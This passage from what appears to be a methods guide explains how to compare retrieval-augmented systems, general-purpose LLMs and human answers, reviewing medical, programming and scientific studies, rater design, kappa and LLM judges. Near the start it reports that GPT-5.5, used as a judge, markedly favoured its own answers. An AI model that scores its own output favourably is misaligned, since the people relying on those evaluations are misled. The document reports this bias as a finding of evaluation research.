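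Feng and colleagues then had the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs. Like the physicians, the models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, but their rankings of the others differed. Kendall's tau measures agreement between rankings, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Compared with the physicians' rankings, Gemini's averaged 0.47, Claude's 0.27 and GPT-5.5's −0.20. GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges did not improve agreement with the physicians, giving a tau of −0.07.

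### Objections and interests

Peer reviewers also objected that the NYU-led team had queried the clinical tools through websites and the general-purpose models through APIs. Hidden instructions or limits on a website could have changed the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the clinical tools had no public API. One reviewer then suggested matching the length or format of the answers, but the team declined because layout is part of what clinicians experience when they use a tool. That is reasonable for comparing products, but it mixes the effect of presentation with any effect of retrieval on the content of the answers.

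OpenEvidence called for the article's retraction and told Spichak that the public benchmarks were contaminated, meaning that the general-purpose models had probably seen them in training. The objection has some merit for the MedQA and HealthBench results but doesn't apply to the private queries. Two months later, OpenEvidence still announced its own perfect MedQA score. The company that makes UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set, whereas Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings.

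Both studies also raise questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence alleged that the NYU-led team had asked for API access for a competing in-house tool, and that the article "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the article's authors, said the team had disclosed relevant interests as its institution and the journal required. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the article suggests hospitals develop their own models.

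Feng and colleagues declare no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but they say the company helped design the data collection, carried it out and paid the raters. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 took part. The response rate was higher among physicians who already used OpenEvidence (2.4%) than among those who did not (1.3%). To limit the company's influence, the lead author analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which. Another author, Anupam Jena, led the study of OpenEvidence use that Harvard Medical School described. That study had three OpenEvidence employees among its authors.

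### Why the results reversed

General-purpose models did better on queries that clinicians had put to a GPT, while OpenEvidence did better on queries that physicians had sent to it. Feng and colleagues had also excluded follow-up questions and tasks such as translation and summarisation, which left questions like "What size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass?" A tool that searches the medical literature should do well on those.

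But the source of the queries cannot be the whole explanation, because the two teams also disagreed about HealthBench. TechTarget reports that GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 on it in the NYU-led study, while OpenEvidence scored 62.6. In the other study, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers on HealthBench too, though by less than on its own users' queries. The NYU-led study used LLM judges, but that probably doesn't explain the difference either, since LLM judges in the other study also generally put OpenEvidence first.

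Newer general-purpose models alone cannot explain the reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average in the first study, where it was a preview version, but lost to OpenEvidence in the second. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but it publishes no version numbers. Other possible causes are the raters, the criteria, the uniform layout, and whether answers were scored singly or compared. Because all of these changed at once, the two studies cannot show which caused the reversal.

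A new study could separate some of the causes by using one saved set of answers to both groups of queries and having the same raters score half of the answers individually and half in pairs. Question selection would be responsible if the winner changed with the queries, and the scale would be responsible if it changed with the rating format.

It would also help to know who asked each question, because between 35% and 88% of OpenEvidence queries, depending on the specialty, fall outside the asker's own field. A cardiologist can check an answer about heart failure, but may misjudge what a dermatologist who asked the question needed explained. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that matching raters to questions by specialty may improve judgements of accuracy but worsen judgements of clinical utility.

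### What the human answers stand for

Neither study included human answers. A log of queries to a machine doesn't contain any, so researchers who want a human baseline must either collect questions and answers from a place where people answer one another or commission answers. Collected answers are what askers received, including hurried replies in a chat room. Commissioning answers gives a better indication of what experts can do, but few people would receive such careful help.

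The best-known medical comparison used existing human answers. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions, each with a reply from a verified physician, from a Reddit forum where volunteers answer the public's medical questions. They put the same questions to ChatGPT in December 2022, and three health professionals judged each pair of answers without knowing which was which. The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations and rated 78.5% of its answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'.

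The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. The physicians were unpaid, were writing to strangers without access to medical records, and had no reason to write for the professionals who later judged their replies. The result shows that an early version of ChatGPT could write answers that professionals preferred to brief volunteer replies, but not how it would have compared with the same physicians in their own clinics, where they know their patients and can ask questions.

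For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI instead commissioned the answers, asking physicians to write the best reply they could to a health conversation. Some could search the web but not use AI, while others could also start from answers by OpenAI's models. An LLM marked every reply against criteria that physicians had written for that conversation. Physicians working without AI scored lower than the models. Those who started from answers by the September 2024 models improved on them, but those who started from answers by the April 2025 models did not.

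This baseline is stronger because the physicians were trying to write a complete answer and had time to look things up. But they were not used to writing as a chatbot would, and they earned marks for each expected point they included, a method that can penalise brevity. When Zhao and colleagues told two models to vary how fully they answered, scores on their benchmark rose by about 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every 1,000 extra characters. At that rate, an answer 2,000 characters shorter would score about 0.12 lower, though the rate may differ for human writers and for HealthBench. A physician used to writing short notes could lose marks for leaving out points they knew but thought too obvious to mention.

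The right human baseline depends on the decision. A team that wants a model to take over questions in a busy chat room should compare it with the replies people get there now, including hurried ones. A team that wants a model to replace a maintainer's written guidance needs answers from a maintainer who had time to read the source code and try the commands. The OpenScholar team, whose system answers questions about scientific papers, paid experts to write answers for comparison. If money is short, researchers can commission careful answers to a quarter of the questions and report the model's win rate against both kinds of answer. A model that beats the chat replies but loses to the careful answers could still be worth using.

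Before accepting a report that a model beat humans, a reader can check what "human" means by asking:

- Who wrote the answers, and did they know this subject or only the general field?
- Were they writing for the person who asked, for the public or for the raters? A reply to a colleague can leave out background that a rater will miss.
- How long did they have, and did anyone pay them?
- Could they use the documents, search tools and records they would normally have? Could they use AI?
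- Could they ask the asker a question, or did the study allow only one reply?
- Did the researchers take the first reply, the best reply or a random one, and what happened to questions nobody answered?
- Did the researchers limit the length of the machine answers but not the human ones, or the reverse?
- Does the headline still sound important with these details in place of the word "human"? For Ayers and colleagues it would read: "Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to short replies by volunteer physicians on Reddit."

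## Preparing the machine answers so that retrieval is what differs

To measure what retrieval adds, researchers need two machine answers to each question, differing only in whether the model received retrieved passages. The same model version should write both on the same day, with the same instructions and settings. In the Firefox study, these conditions were not quite matched, because the unaided answers came from the ChatGPT website and the retrieval-augmented ones did not.

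Companies sometimes change the model behind a product without changing its name, so researchers should ask for a dated version where the provider offers one. They should also fix the temperature, T, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. The model gives each possible next word i a score z_i and picks it with probability proportional to e^(z_i/T). If there are only two possible words, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5.

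Because of this randomness, two answers to the same question can differ even when the set-up is identical. A careful team therefore generates a second unaided answer to some questions. If raters find that the two unaided answers differ as much as an unaided and a retrieval-augmented answer do, the team has no evidence that retrieval caused the difference.

### A website on one side, an API on the other

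*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* (Pearson, Reyburn and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o with and without passages from two UK cancer charities. The team wrote 17 questions that patients often ask and used the same prompts for both versions. But the retrieval version ran through the API and the plain version ran through the ChatGPT website, whose settings the team could not match. They call the comparison "pragmatic and exploratory".

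Seven specialist nurses each rated the same eight pairs of answers on six qualities, with up to five points for each quality. The retrieval-augmented answers averaged 24.23 out of 30 and the plain answers 21.54. The provision of sources and references accounted for 2.18 points of that 2.69-point difference. The differences on the other five qualities were between 0.02 and 0.16 points, and none was significant.

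The gap in sources is to be expected, since only one version had documents to cite. The other differences are small enough that a different temperature or a hidden instruction could have created them, or concealed larger ones. The retrieval-augmented answers were also about 20% longer (371 words versus 309) and harder to read. The study cannot show whether retrieval or the interface was responsible.

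A third set of answers, from GPT-4o through the API without retrieval, would have separated the effect of retrieval from that of the interface. If the nurses had given that set an average of 22.5, retrieval would account for 24.23 − 22.5 = 1.73 points of the gain, and the change of interface for the other 0.96. The nurses had no time for a third set, since eight pairs had taken about an hour in a pilot. But the team could have replaced the website answers with API answers without taking more of the nurses' time.

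Pearson and colleagues also had an LLM rate all 17 pairs. It scored the retrieval-augmented answers higher, which they again attribute to sources, but accuracy contributed more of the 1.48-point gain (0.76 points, compared with 0.65 for sources). The LLM was the retrieval-augmented version of GPT-4o, so it may have given higher scores to answers that matched its own corpus.

### Following the passages through the system

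In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by giving GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B the same prompt with and without retrieval, and keeping each model's temperature the same. Half of the 200 questions came from patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The system searched medical articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia, and passed the 16 best passages to the model.

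Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgements about the 800 answers and the material behind them, checking each stage separately. Each question had a list of essential statements that a good answer should contain, 1,925 in all. Checking each statement against 16 passages took 30,800 judgements. The experts made another 26,032 to match the models' references to the retrieved passages, 15,970 on whether statements in the answers were correct, and 7,700 on whether the answers covered the essential statements.

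Only 22% of the passages the search retrieved supported any essential statement, even partly, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages did. Together the passages supported 33% of the essential statements. The search did worse on the exam questions, whose long case histories contain many details that can mislead it.

The models then selected which passages to use. An average question had about 3.5 relevant passages. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of these, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones. The table gives the results for this stage and for the final answers.

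| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.2% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| Answers with no factual error, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers with no factual error, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |
| Change in share of statements that were correct | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Change in share of answers covering every essential statement | −2.5 points | −2.5 points |
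| Change in share of essential statements covered | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

Every change is for the worse, though most are small. GPT-4o's six-point drop amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and some of it could be chance, since there was only one answer per question in each condition. On the full set of exam questions from which the team drew its sample, retrieval lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 71.1% to 70.5%, but lowered Llama's from 49.4% to 45.8%.

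Some errors clearly began with the search. When a patient asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the system retrieved text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her. Another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Without retrieval, both models gave the length of the illness, but with retrieval they gave the length of the flu season.

The stage-by-stage checks also let the team measure what happened when the search failed. When no passage supported an essential statement, Llama's coverage of that statement fell from 51.3% without retrieval to 44.8% with it, and GPT-4o's fell from 64.2% to 62.1%. The irrelevant passages seem to have led the models to omit statements they could make without retrieval. When a passage supported the statement and the model cited it, coverage rose from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama and from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o.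 This comparison is weaker evidence, because the model selects which passages to cite and may be more likely to cite one that supports a point it would have made anyway.

The drop does not show that retrieval is bad for medical questions in general. Kim and colleagues improved the system by filtering out irrelevant passages and using the model's draft answer as the search query. Llama's accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, was 52.8% without retrieval and 64.8% with the improved system.

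Even the number of passages retrieved can determine whether retrieval appears to help or harm. On another exam benchmark, MMLU-Pro, Llama scored 62.0% without retrieval, 58.3% with 16 passages from the standard system and 64.2% with 32. Researchers should choose the number on a separate set of questions before the study begins. If they try several numbers on the test questions and report the best result, they will overstate what retrieval adds. The headline gains for the improved system were calculated this way.

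### Extra conditions

Few teams can pay for 80,000 expert judgements. They can learn some of the same things by giving the model different passages and comparing the ratings of its answers. Suppose experts read answers to 100 questions under four conditions, with these results:

| What the model receives | Helpful answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 50 |
| The question and irrelevant passages | 45 |
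| The question and the passages the search found | 60 |
| The question and hand-picked correct passages | 85 |

With only the first and third conditions, the team would know that retrieval added ten helpful answers. The irrelevant passages show that extra text by itself reduces the number of helpful answers by five, so the content of the retrieved passages adds 15. The hand-picked passages show that a better search could add about 25 more. The last 15 questions need something else, such as a model that uses the passages more accurately or a chance to ask the asker what they meant.

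A comparison can isolate the effect of retrieval only if everything else stays fixed. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a set of tests that vary only the evidence given to the model, which is either nothing, retrieved passages, hand-picked passages or the complete source text. According to the paper, hand-picked passages do not set a strict upper limit on performance, because a retrieved passage may include useful neighbouring text that the person picking left out.

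The amount of text can also differ between conditions. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark built on published meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), addresses this with two versions of the hand-picked condition. In one, GPT-5.4 receives only the correct articles. In the other, it receives the correct articles followed by ordinary search results, which keeps the total number of articles the same. If the model does well in the first version and badly in the second, the search results are distracting it. *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) also matches the number of retrieved passages to the number of hand-picked ones, and it caps answer length. Even with the hand-picked passages, answers covered only 62% to 65% of the expected content.

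Results from these tests vary widely with the model and the questions. In *CUE-R* (2026), the small model Qwen-3 8B answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. It scored 0.58 for correctness with retrieval and 0.22 without. But in the pilot for *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), which took half its questions from HotpotQA, four small models all did better without retrieval than with any of three search methods.

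The researchers then gave the models passages that were certain to contain the answer. The largest model, with seven billion parameters, correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions classed as unknown to it, compared with 8.0% when it relied on the search. The scoring counted an answer only if it matched the expected words exactly, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently. Still, a team with a model like this would gain more from replacing the model than from improving the search.

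Experts have to read another answer for each condition, and the hand-picked condition also needs someone who knows the subject to pick the correct passages. A team with little rating time could run the hand-picked condition on a quarter of the questions. It should choose those questions at random, because the ones with easily found passages are probably also the easiest to answer.

### Telling the model what to do with the passages

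One part of the prompt has to change when retrieval is on, because the model needs some instruction about the passages. That instruction can change the result by itself. Henkel, Levonian and colleagues tested this in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering* (2024), using GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. For each of 51 questions that students had posted on a mathematics help site, their system retrieved one section of an algebra textbook.

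The model answered every question three times. First, it acted as a tutor without the textbook. Second, it received the textbook section and could borrow examples and wording "only if it is relevant". Third, the prompt included the instruction "Reference content from this textbook section in your response". Nine educators and designers of educational technology then ranked the answers, with three or four judging the answers to each question.

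Raters preferred the answers written under the permissive instruction to both of the others. They ranked the answers that stuck closely to the textbook about the same as those written without it. A study using the same passages would therefore report that retrieval improved the answers if it used the permissive instruction, but not if it used the strict one.

The raters may have disliked strict answers because a textbook section rarely fits a student's question exactly. Three of the authors judged only a third of the sections even partly relevant. But Henkel and colleagues found no significant link between a section's relevance and which answer raters preferred. Raters also did not see the permissive answers as significantly closer to the textbook than the unaided ones, so it is unclear why they liked the permissive answers more. Giving the model the permissive instruction with an unrelated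 section would have shown whether the textbook's content affected their preference.

Preference may also be the wrong guide. A school that has to follow a curriculum might want the strict version even if tutors like it less. No students took part in the ranking. A team that needs its system to stay within approved documents should test the strict instruction, since it will use that one. Other teams can try several wordings on spare questions, settle on one and print it in full in the report.

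### When the comparison is between products

Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, asked more broadly whether AI systems could answer research questions about high-temperature superconductors as well as an expert. These materials carry electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and physicists still disagree about why. Twelve leading specialists wrote 67 questions, such as what evidence supports one of the competing explanations. They also helped build a corpus of 1,726 experimental papers, starting from the references in 15 review articles.

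Six systems answered the questions in December 2024. ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 could search the web. The other two used the curated corpus: NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents the user supplies, and a retrieval system the team built with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Nine experts graded the text of the answers without seeing the systems' names. They rated balance, factual comprehensiveness, succinctness and supporting evidence separately, each as bad (0), ok (1) or good (2).

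NotebookLM ranked first for balance, comprehensiveness and evidence, significantly ahead of each of the other five systems on all three. Accounts of its succinctness conflict. The article reports a marginal advantage for NotebookLM, but *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, by two of the same authors (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), describes it as the least succinct of the six. The p-values show that NotebookLM differed significantly from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude, which does not fit a marginal advantage, but they do not show the direction of the difference.

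The team's own system did less well with the same papers. On comprehensiveness it did not differ significantly from any of the four web systems, and on evidence it may have done worse than most of them. Every system received the same number of grades, so a smaller p-value generally means a larger gap. On evidence, NotebookLM's p-value was 0.0000002 against the custom system, compared with 0.011 against ChatGPT, 0.012 against Gemini and 0.036 against Perplexity. The custom system therefore seems to have ranked below those three and above only Claude. The same method applied to balance and comprehensiveness gives the top three that Venugopalan and Kim report (NotebookLM, Gemini and the custom system), so it seems sound. Yet according to the article's abstract, both curated systems gave better-supported answers.

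The study by Guo and colleagues cannot establish their conclusion that grounding answers in the experimental literature improved them, because the systems differed in too many other ways. They used different models and search methods. NotebookLM also had a glossary of materials and terms, and its prompt asked for a "summary of major different perspectives", which is close to what the experts graded as balance. The example questions asked only for experimental references, links and a concise answer. Some of NotebookLM's lead on balance may have come from the extra instruction, which the team could also have given to the web systems.

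None of the six systems answered without retrieval either, so the study cannot measure what retrieval adds. It compares whole products and their sources. That is useful to a physicist choosing a tool, although the products have changed since 2024 and several authors work for Google, which makes NotebookLM. The experts' comments give better evidence about the sources. The web systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed papers. The curated systems avoided those but missed relevant papers in their own corpus when the papers did not use the question's terms.

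To test the corpus, the team could have run its own system four times with the same model and prompt, giving it no documents, then web search results, then the 1,726 papers, then both the papers and web search results. Comparing the first two runs would show what ordinary web search adds, and comparing the second and third would show what the experts' selection adds.

### When the general LLM can search

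The same problem now affects studies meant to include a general LLM. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Search between October and December 2024, according to the online encyclopedia LIMSWiki. A current assistant may answer one question from its training and the next from web pages, so some answers labelled as general-LLM may be retrieval-augmented.

Suppose a team compares its retrieval system with such an assistant on 100 questions, and the assistant searches the web for 60 of them. The team's system wins half of those 60 comparisons and 70% of the other 40, which makes 30 + 28 = 58 wins. A report that the system beat "a general LLM" 58% of the time would not describe how it did against the assistant either with search or without it. The team can't just use the 40 questions answered without a search, because the assistant probably searched when a question concerned something recent or obscure, and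 retrieval should help most on those questions. To know how a general LLM would have done on all 100, the team has to run it again with search switched off, preferably through an API, and check the logs to make sure that search stayed off.

Many teams will also want to test the assistant with search, because their staff already use it. They can include both versions if they label them separately.

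The *GUIDE-LLM checklist*, a list of reporting standards for research that uses LLMs, covers most of what a study should record about the model. It includes the exact version, the date, whether access was through an API or a website, the temperature and other settings, the full prompt, any system-wide instructions, and whether the session kept anything from earlier exchanges. If a researcher asks all the questions in one chat, the model can draw on its earlier answers, so each question should start a new session.

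A study of retrieval should also record what the model was given. The team should keep a dated copy of the corpus and note how the system split and ranked the documents and how many passages it passed to the model. For each question, the team should save those passages or, for web search, the queries and the text of the pages, since pages change. If an expert later marks an answer wrong, the team can check whether the search missed the right passage or the model used it incorrectly.

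## Choosing raters and measuring their agreement

A suitable rater knows the exact subject of the question. An engineer who has spent ten years on Firefox's graphics code may never have changed a build setting, and could miss the fault in GPT-4o's answer about the slow build. The rater should also read the answer much as the asker would, have no stake in any of the sources, and have time to check the claims in the answers. Few people meet all these requirements, so researchers have to decide which matter most for their study.

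### When the requirements conflict

In a small field, the most knowledgeable raters have often written the human answers they would be rating. The Firefox engineer who recognised their own hurried reply did not favour it, but another might have. Researchers can avoid this by recording who wrote each answer and giving the question to a different rater. Experts who wrote none of the retrieval corpus are harder to find. An engineer who wrote Mozilla's page on build options may favour a retrieval-augmented answer because it repeats that page. People who built the tool or use it every day should not rate its answers unless the researchers report their ratings separately.

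Expertise can also make a rater less like the asker. An expert who reads "add this to your mozconfig" knows where that file is and may not notice that a newcomer would be stuck. But newcomers cannot replace the experts. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked 300 non-experts to evaluate medical answers from doctors and from an LLM. The participants considered the LLM's answers as valid as the doctors', even when physicians had rated the LLM's accuracy as low. It is better to have experts judge whether an answer is right and newcomers write down what they would do next after reading it. Researchers should report the two results separately, because fixing an error is different from making a correct answer easier to follow.

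Checking answers takes longer than most studies allow. The nurses who rated answers about gynaecological cancer needed about an hour for eight pairs, or less than four minutes per answer. At four minutes each, a Firefox engineer rating 30 answers to ten questions would need two hours. Trying the commands might take ten minutes per answer, or five hours in total. If the engineers don't have that much time, an assistant can test the links and commands beforehand and give them the results, though they will then know more than the asker would.

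### Physicians in several regions

*Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether physicians' preferences varied with where they worked and how long they had practised. Between March and May 2025, 52 physicians ranked three answers to each of three questions from a Reddit medical forum. One answer came from a verified physician, one from ChatGPT with GPT-4 and one from Meta AI, shown in random order with the sources hidden.

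ChatGPT had the best mean rank at 1.63, followed by Meta AI at 1.83 and the physicians at 2.53. If the raters had no preference, each source would average 2. ChatGPT ranked above the physician in 118 of 150 comparisons and above Meta AI in 86 of them. The table shows how ChatGPT's rank varied.

| Group of raters | Physicians | ChatGPT's mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 25 | 1.55 |
| Africa | 13 | 1.59 |
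| Asia | 8 | 1.91 |
| Less than 5 years in practice | 28 | 1.58 |
| 10 to 15 years | 6 | 1.56 |
| More than 15 years | 9 | 1.75 |

The physicians' answers came last in every region and at every level of experience, so the preference for AI answers over these Reddit replies does not seem to depend on one group. The differences between groups are much less certain. The gap between Asia and North America is about twice its standard error if all the rankings are independent, but each physician rater supplied three rankings, which makes the evidence weaker. The results show no steady trend with experience.

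The survey cannot compare countries because it recorded only regions, and some regions had almost no respondents. Meta AI "slightly led" in Europe and the Americas, but each region had only one respondent. The article gives Meta AI's mean rank in Europe as 1.33 in one place and 1.67 in another. For the Americas it gives 1.75 and 1.67, but one person's ranks on three questions cannot average 1.75.

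The raters were not well matched to the questions. More than a quarter were surgeons, and the survey assigned questions at random, whereas the 2026 OpenEvidence comparison matched physicians to questions by specialty. Brooks and colleagues did not measure agreement, reasoning that the rankings expressed personal preferences. But measuring it would have shown whether the physicians had similar preferences. Each question had enough rankings to do this, between five and 7.5 on average (the article gives the number of questions as both 20 and 30).

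### Three developers, three questions

Some panels are too small to rank the sources. *StackRAG Agent* (Abrahamyan and Fard, 2024) describes a retrieval-augmented tool that searches Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions, and uses GPT-4 to write the answer. Three developers used a 1-to-5 scale to score its answers to three questions, along with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, both of which are now old models.

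StackRAG averaged 4.66 for correctness and GPT-4 averaged 4.22, each over nine scores, so the totals were 42 and 38. A single developer could have produced the four-point gap by giving GPT-4 scores of 4, 4 and 3 and StackRAG three 5s, if the other two developers scored the tools equally. The article does not give individual scores, so readers cannot check whether this happened. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tied on correctness, which suggests that the test could not easily separate even those two models.

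Even if all three developers had preferred StackRAG, that would have been weak evidence that most developers prefer it. If developers in general have no preference and each of the three picks a favourite at random, all three will pick StackRAG one time in eight. With five developers, the chance falls to one in 32. Adding developers would not make up for having only three questions, since StackRAG may have found good Stack Overflow posts for those three. Abrahamyan and Fard call the evaluation "initial", and it is useful as a first step because the developers said they valued the links in StackRAG's answers, which is a good reason to study links in a larger test.

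### More questions or more ratings per question

Suppose a team can collect 240 ratings, each a choice between source A and source B. On half of the questions, experts choose A 90% of the time, and on the other half they choose it 30% of the time. A's true win rate is therefore 60%. The team's estimate of this rate has a variance of 0.09/N + 0.15/(N × K), where N is the number of questions and K is the number of ratings per question. The 0.09 comes from differences between questions and the 0.15 from differences between ratings of the same question. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is the square root of that variance.

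| Questions | Ratings per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 | 3.2 points |
| 80 | 3 | 4.2 points |
| 48 | 5 | 5.0 points |

Spreading the ratings over more questions gives the best estimate, because extra ratings of one question provide no information about the others. But the calculation assumes that no rater leans towards A or B overall. If raters' leanings have a standard deviation of 10 points, a panel of eight adds an error of 10/√8 = 3.5 points, however many questions each person rates. A panel of 20 adds 2.2 points. Recruiting more raters therefore improves the estimate even if the total number of ratings stays the same. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, explains how to estimate the variation due to questions and raters, and how to use those estimates to choose the number of each.

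Tests with real ratings support this advice for expert panels. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators. They simulated many small studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, then checked how often a second study ranked the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. One rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. Rankings were also much more stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document, with stability roughly doubling for English–German. If different people rate the three answers to a Firefox question, one source can score highest because its rater was lenient.

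Other research seems to recommend the opposite. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between models using ratings of subjective matters, such as whether a comment is toxic, and found that the designs that needed the fewest ratings in total usually had more than ten per item. The recommendations differ partly because the goals differ. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) explains that more items help researchers match the majority verdict, while more raters help them capture the range of opinion. A team deciding whether to add retrieval mainly needs the average preference, so it should favour more questions, whereas a team studying why experts disagree about particular answers needs more ratings of each.

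### An overlap design

Agreement can be measured only if more than one rater scores the same question. In the Firefox study, the four shared questions took up 32 of the 80 sets of ratings, and the main results excluded those 32. The measured agreement also depended heavily on which four questions the team chose.

The same 80 sets could have covered all 52 questions in the main results, with 28 questions rated twice and 24 rated once (56 + 24 = 80). Each engineer would still have had ten questions, seven of them shared. The shared questions should rotate, so that each engineer shares some with the next and engineer 8 shares some with engineer 1. Riley and colleagues used a similar rotation for English–German, with three translators per group of documents. The rotation links every rater to the others, which helps to show whether low scores come from a strict rater or from poor answers.

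The team should choose the shared questions at random and mix them in with the rest, so that raters don't take special care over them. It should also keep an anonymous identifier with every rating, because the analysis can't otherwise account for the same person rating many answers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of this correction in simulated comparisons based on safety ratings of chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one comparison was 0.019 when the analysis ignored which ratings came from the same person, and 0.045 when it took this into account.

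### Percentage agreement and kappa

When two raters judge the same items, percentage agreement is the share of items on which they made the same choice. For example, two engineers might each compare the same 200 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from a retrieval-augmented system and the other from a general LLM.

| | Engineer 2 prefers retrieval | Engineer 2 prefers the general LLM |
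|---|---|---|
| **Engineer 1 prefers retrieval** | 135 | 25 |
| **Engineer 1 prefers the general LLM** | 25 | 15 |

They agree on 135 + 15 = 150 pairs, or 75%. But each prefers retrieval 80% of the time, so they would often agree even if they chose without reading. Both would pick retrieval on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs and the general LLM on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, making 68% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible:

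κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22

If each engineer had preferred retrieval half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 75% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.50. A low kappa can therefore mean that raters preferred one source for nearly every question, leaving few exceptions on which they could agree. Researchers should report percentage agreement, kappa and how often each rater chose each source.

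Researchers should also report how uncertain kappa is. In this example, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.41 with 200 shared pairs, and from −0.28 to 0.72 with 28. A small study can use its shared questions to find a badly worded criterion, but has too few of them to prove that the raters agree.

An average over many answers can be useful even when raters agree little about single answers. When Riley and colleagues compared pairs of English–Chinese translators, the two translators' rankings of the systems had an average Kendall's tau of 0.29 on a single document but 0.85 over all the documents they shared, because most of the disagreement averaged out. High agreement does not guarantee correct ratings, since two engineers with the same outdated idea of the build system will agree on the same wrong answer.

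### Why experts disagree

Sometimes one rater is wrong. For example, an engineer may believe that a build option does not exist, and checking the documentation will show that it does.

In other cases the criterion is vague. Engineers may differ, for instance, over whether a short but incomplete answer is concise. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that many rating criteria have several valid interpretations, so reducing the ratings to a single correct label causes problems. A practice round on spare questions can reveal differences in interpretation before the study begins.

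Raters who understand the criterion in the same way can also imagine different askers. On the Mercurial question, one engineer might picture a newcomer who already has the repository, while another pictures one who doesn't, and neither would be mistaken. The team can describe the asker in the question or report preferences separately for each kind of asker.

A short written reason for each choice helps to distinguish these cases. Raters should record their choices before discussing them, and the team should keep the original ratings. If two engineers talk until they agree, the final ratings will show perfect agreement even though the askers' needs still differ.

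### Language models as raters

An LLM can rate thousands of answers for much less than a panel of experts would cost. One of the larger tests of whether it can replace human judges comes from the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups submit systems for a common evaluation. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o with trained human judges on sentences from 45 sets of retrieval-augmented answers. Both labelled whether the passage each sentence cited gave it full, partial or no support.

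Human raters chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time on 22 topics where they couldn't see its label, and 72% of the time on 14 other topics where they could. Kappa, calculated from the published totals, was about 0.33 and 0.57 respectively. Seeing the label may not explain the whole difference, because the topics also differed, but people are likely to lean towards a suggested label. To get independent human ratings, a study should hide the LLM's label until the human has chosen.

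Another person then judged 537 of the disagreements without help. For those from the first 22 topics, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31%. Some human judges had overlooked supporting text in the middle of a passage. GPT-4o had also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same. Human labels are therefore not always better, but the extra judge did not look at cases where GPT-4o and the first human agreed, so any mistakes they shared would have gone unnoticed.

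The two agreed more closely when comparing whole systems, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79 between their rankings. But the judges were given the evidence. Someone rating a Firefox answer has to know or find out how Firefox works, which is harder for a person or an LLM. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 49 medical studies. LLM judges' agreement with experts, on various measures, was between 0.82 and 0.93 for structured documents but between 0.47 and 0.71 for complex reasoning.

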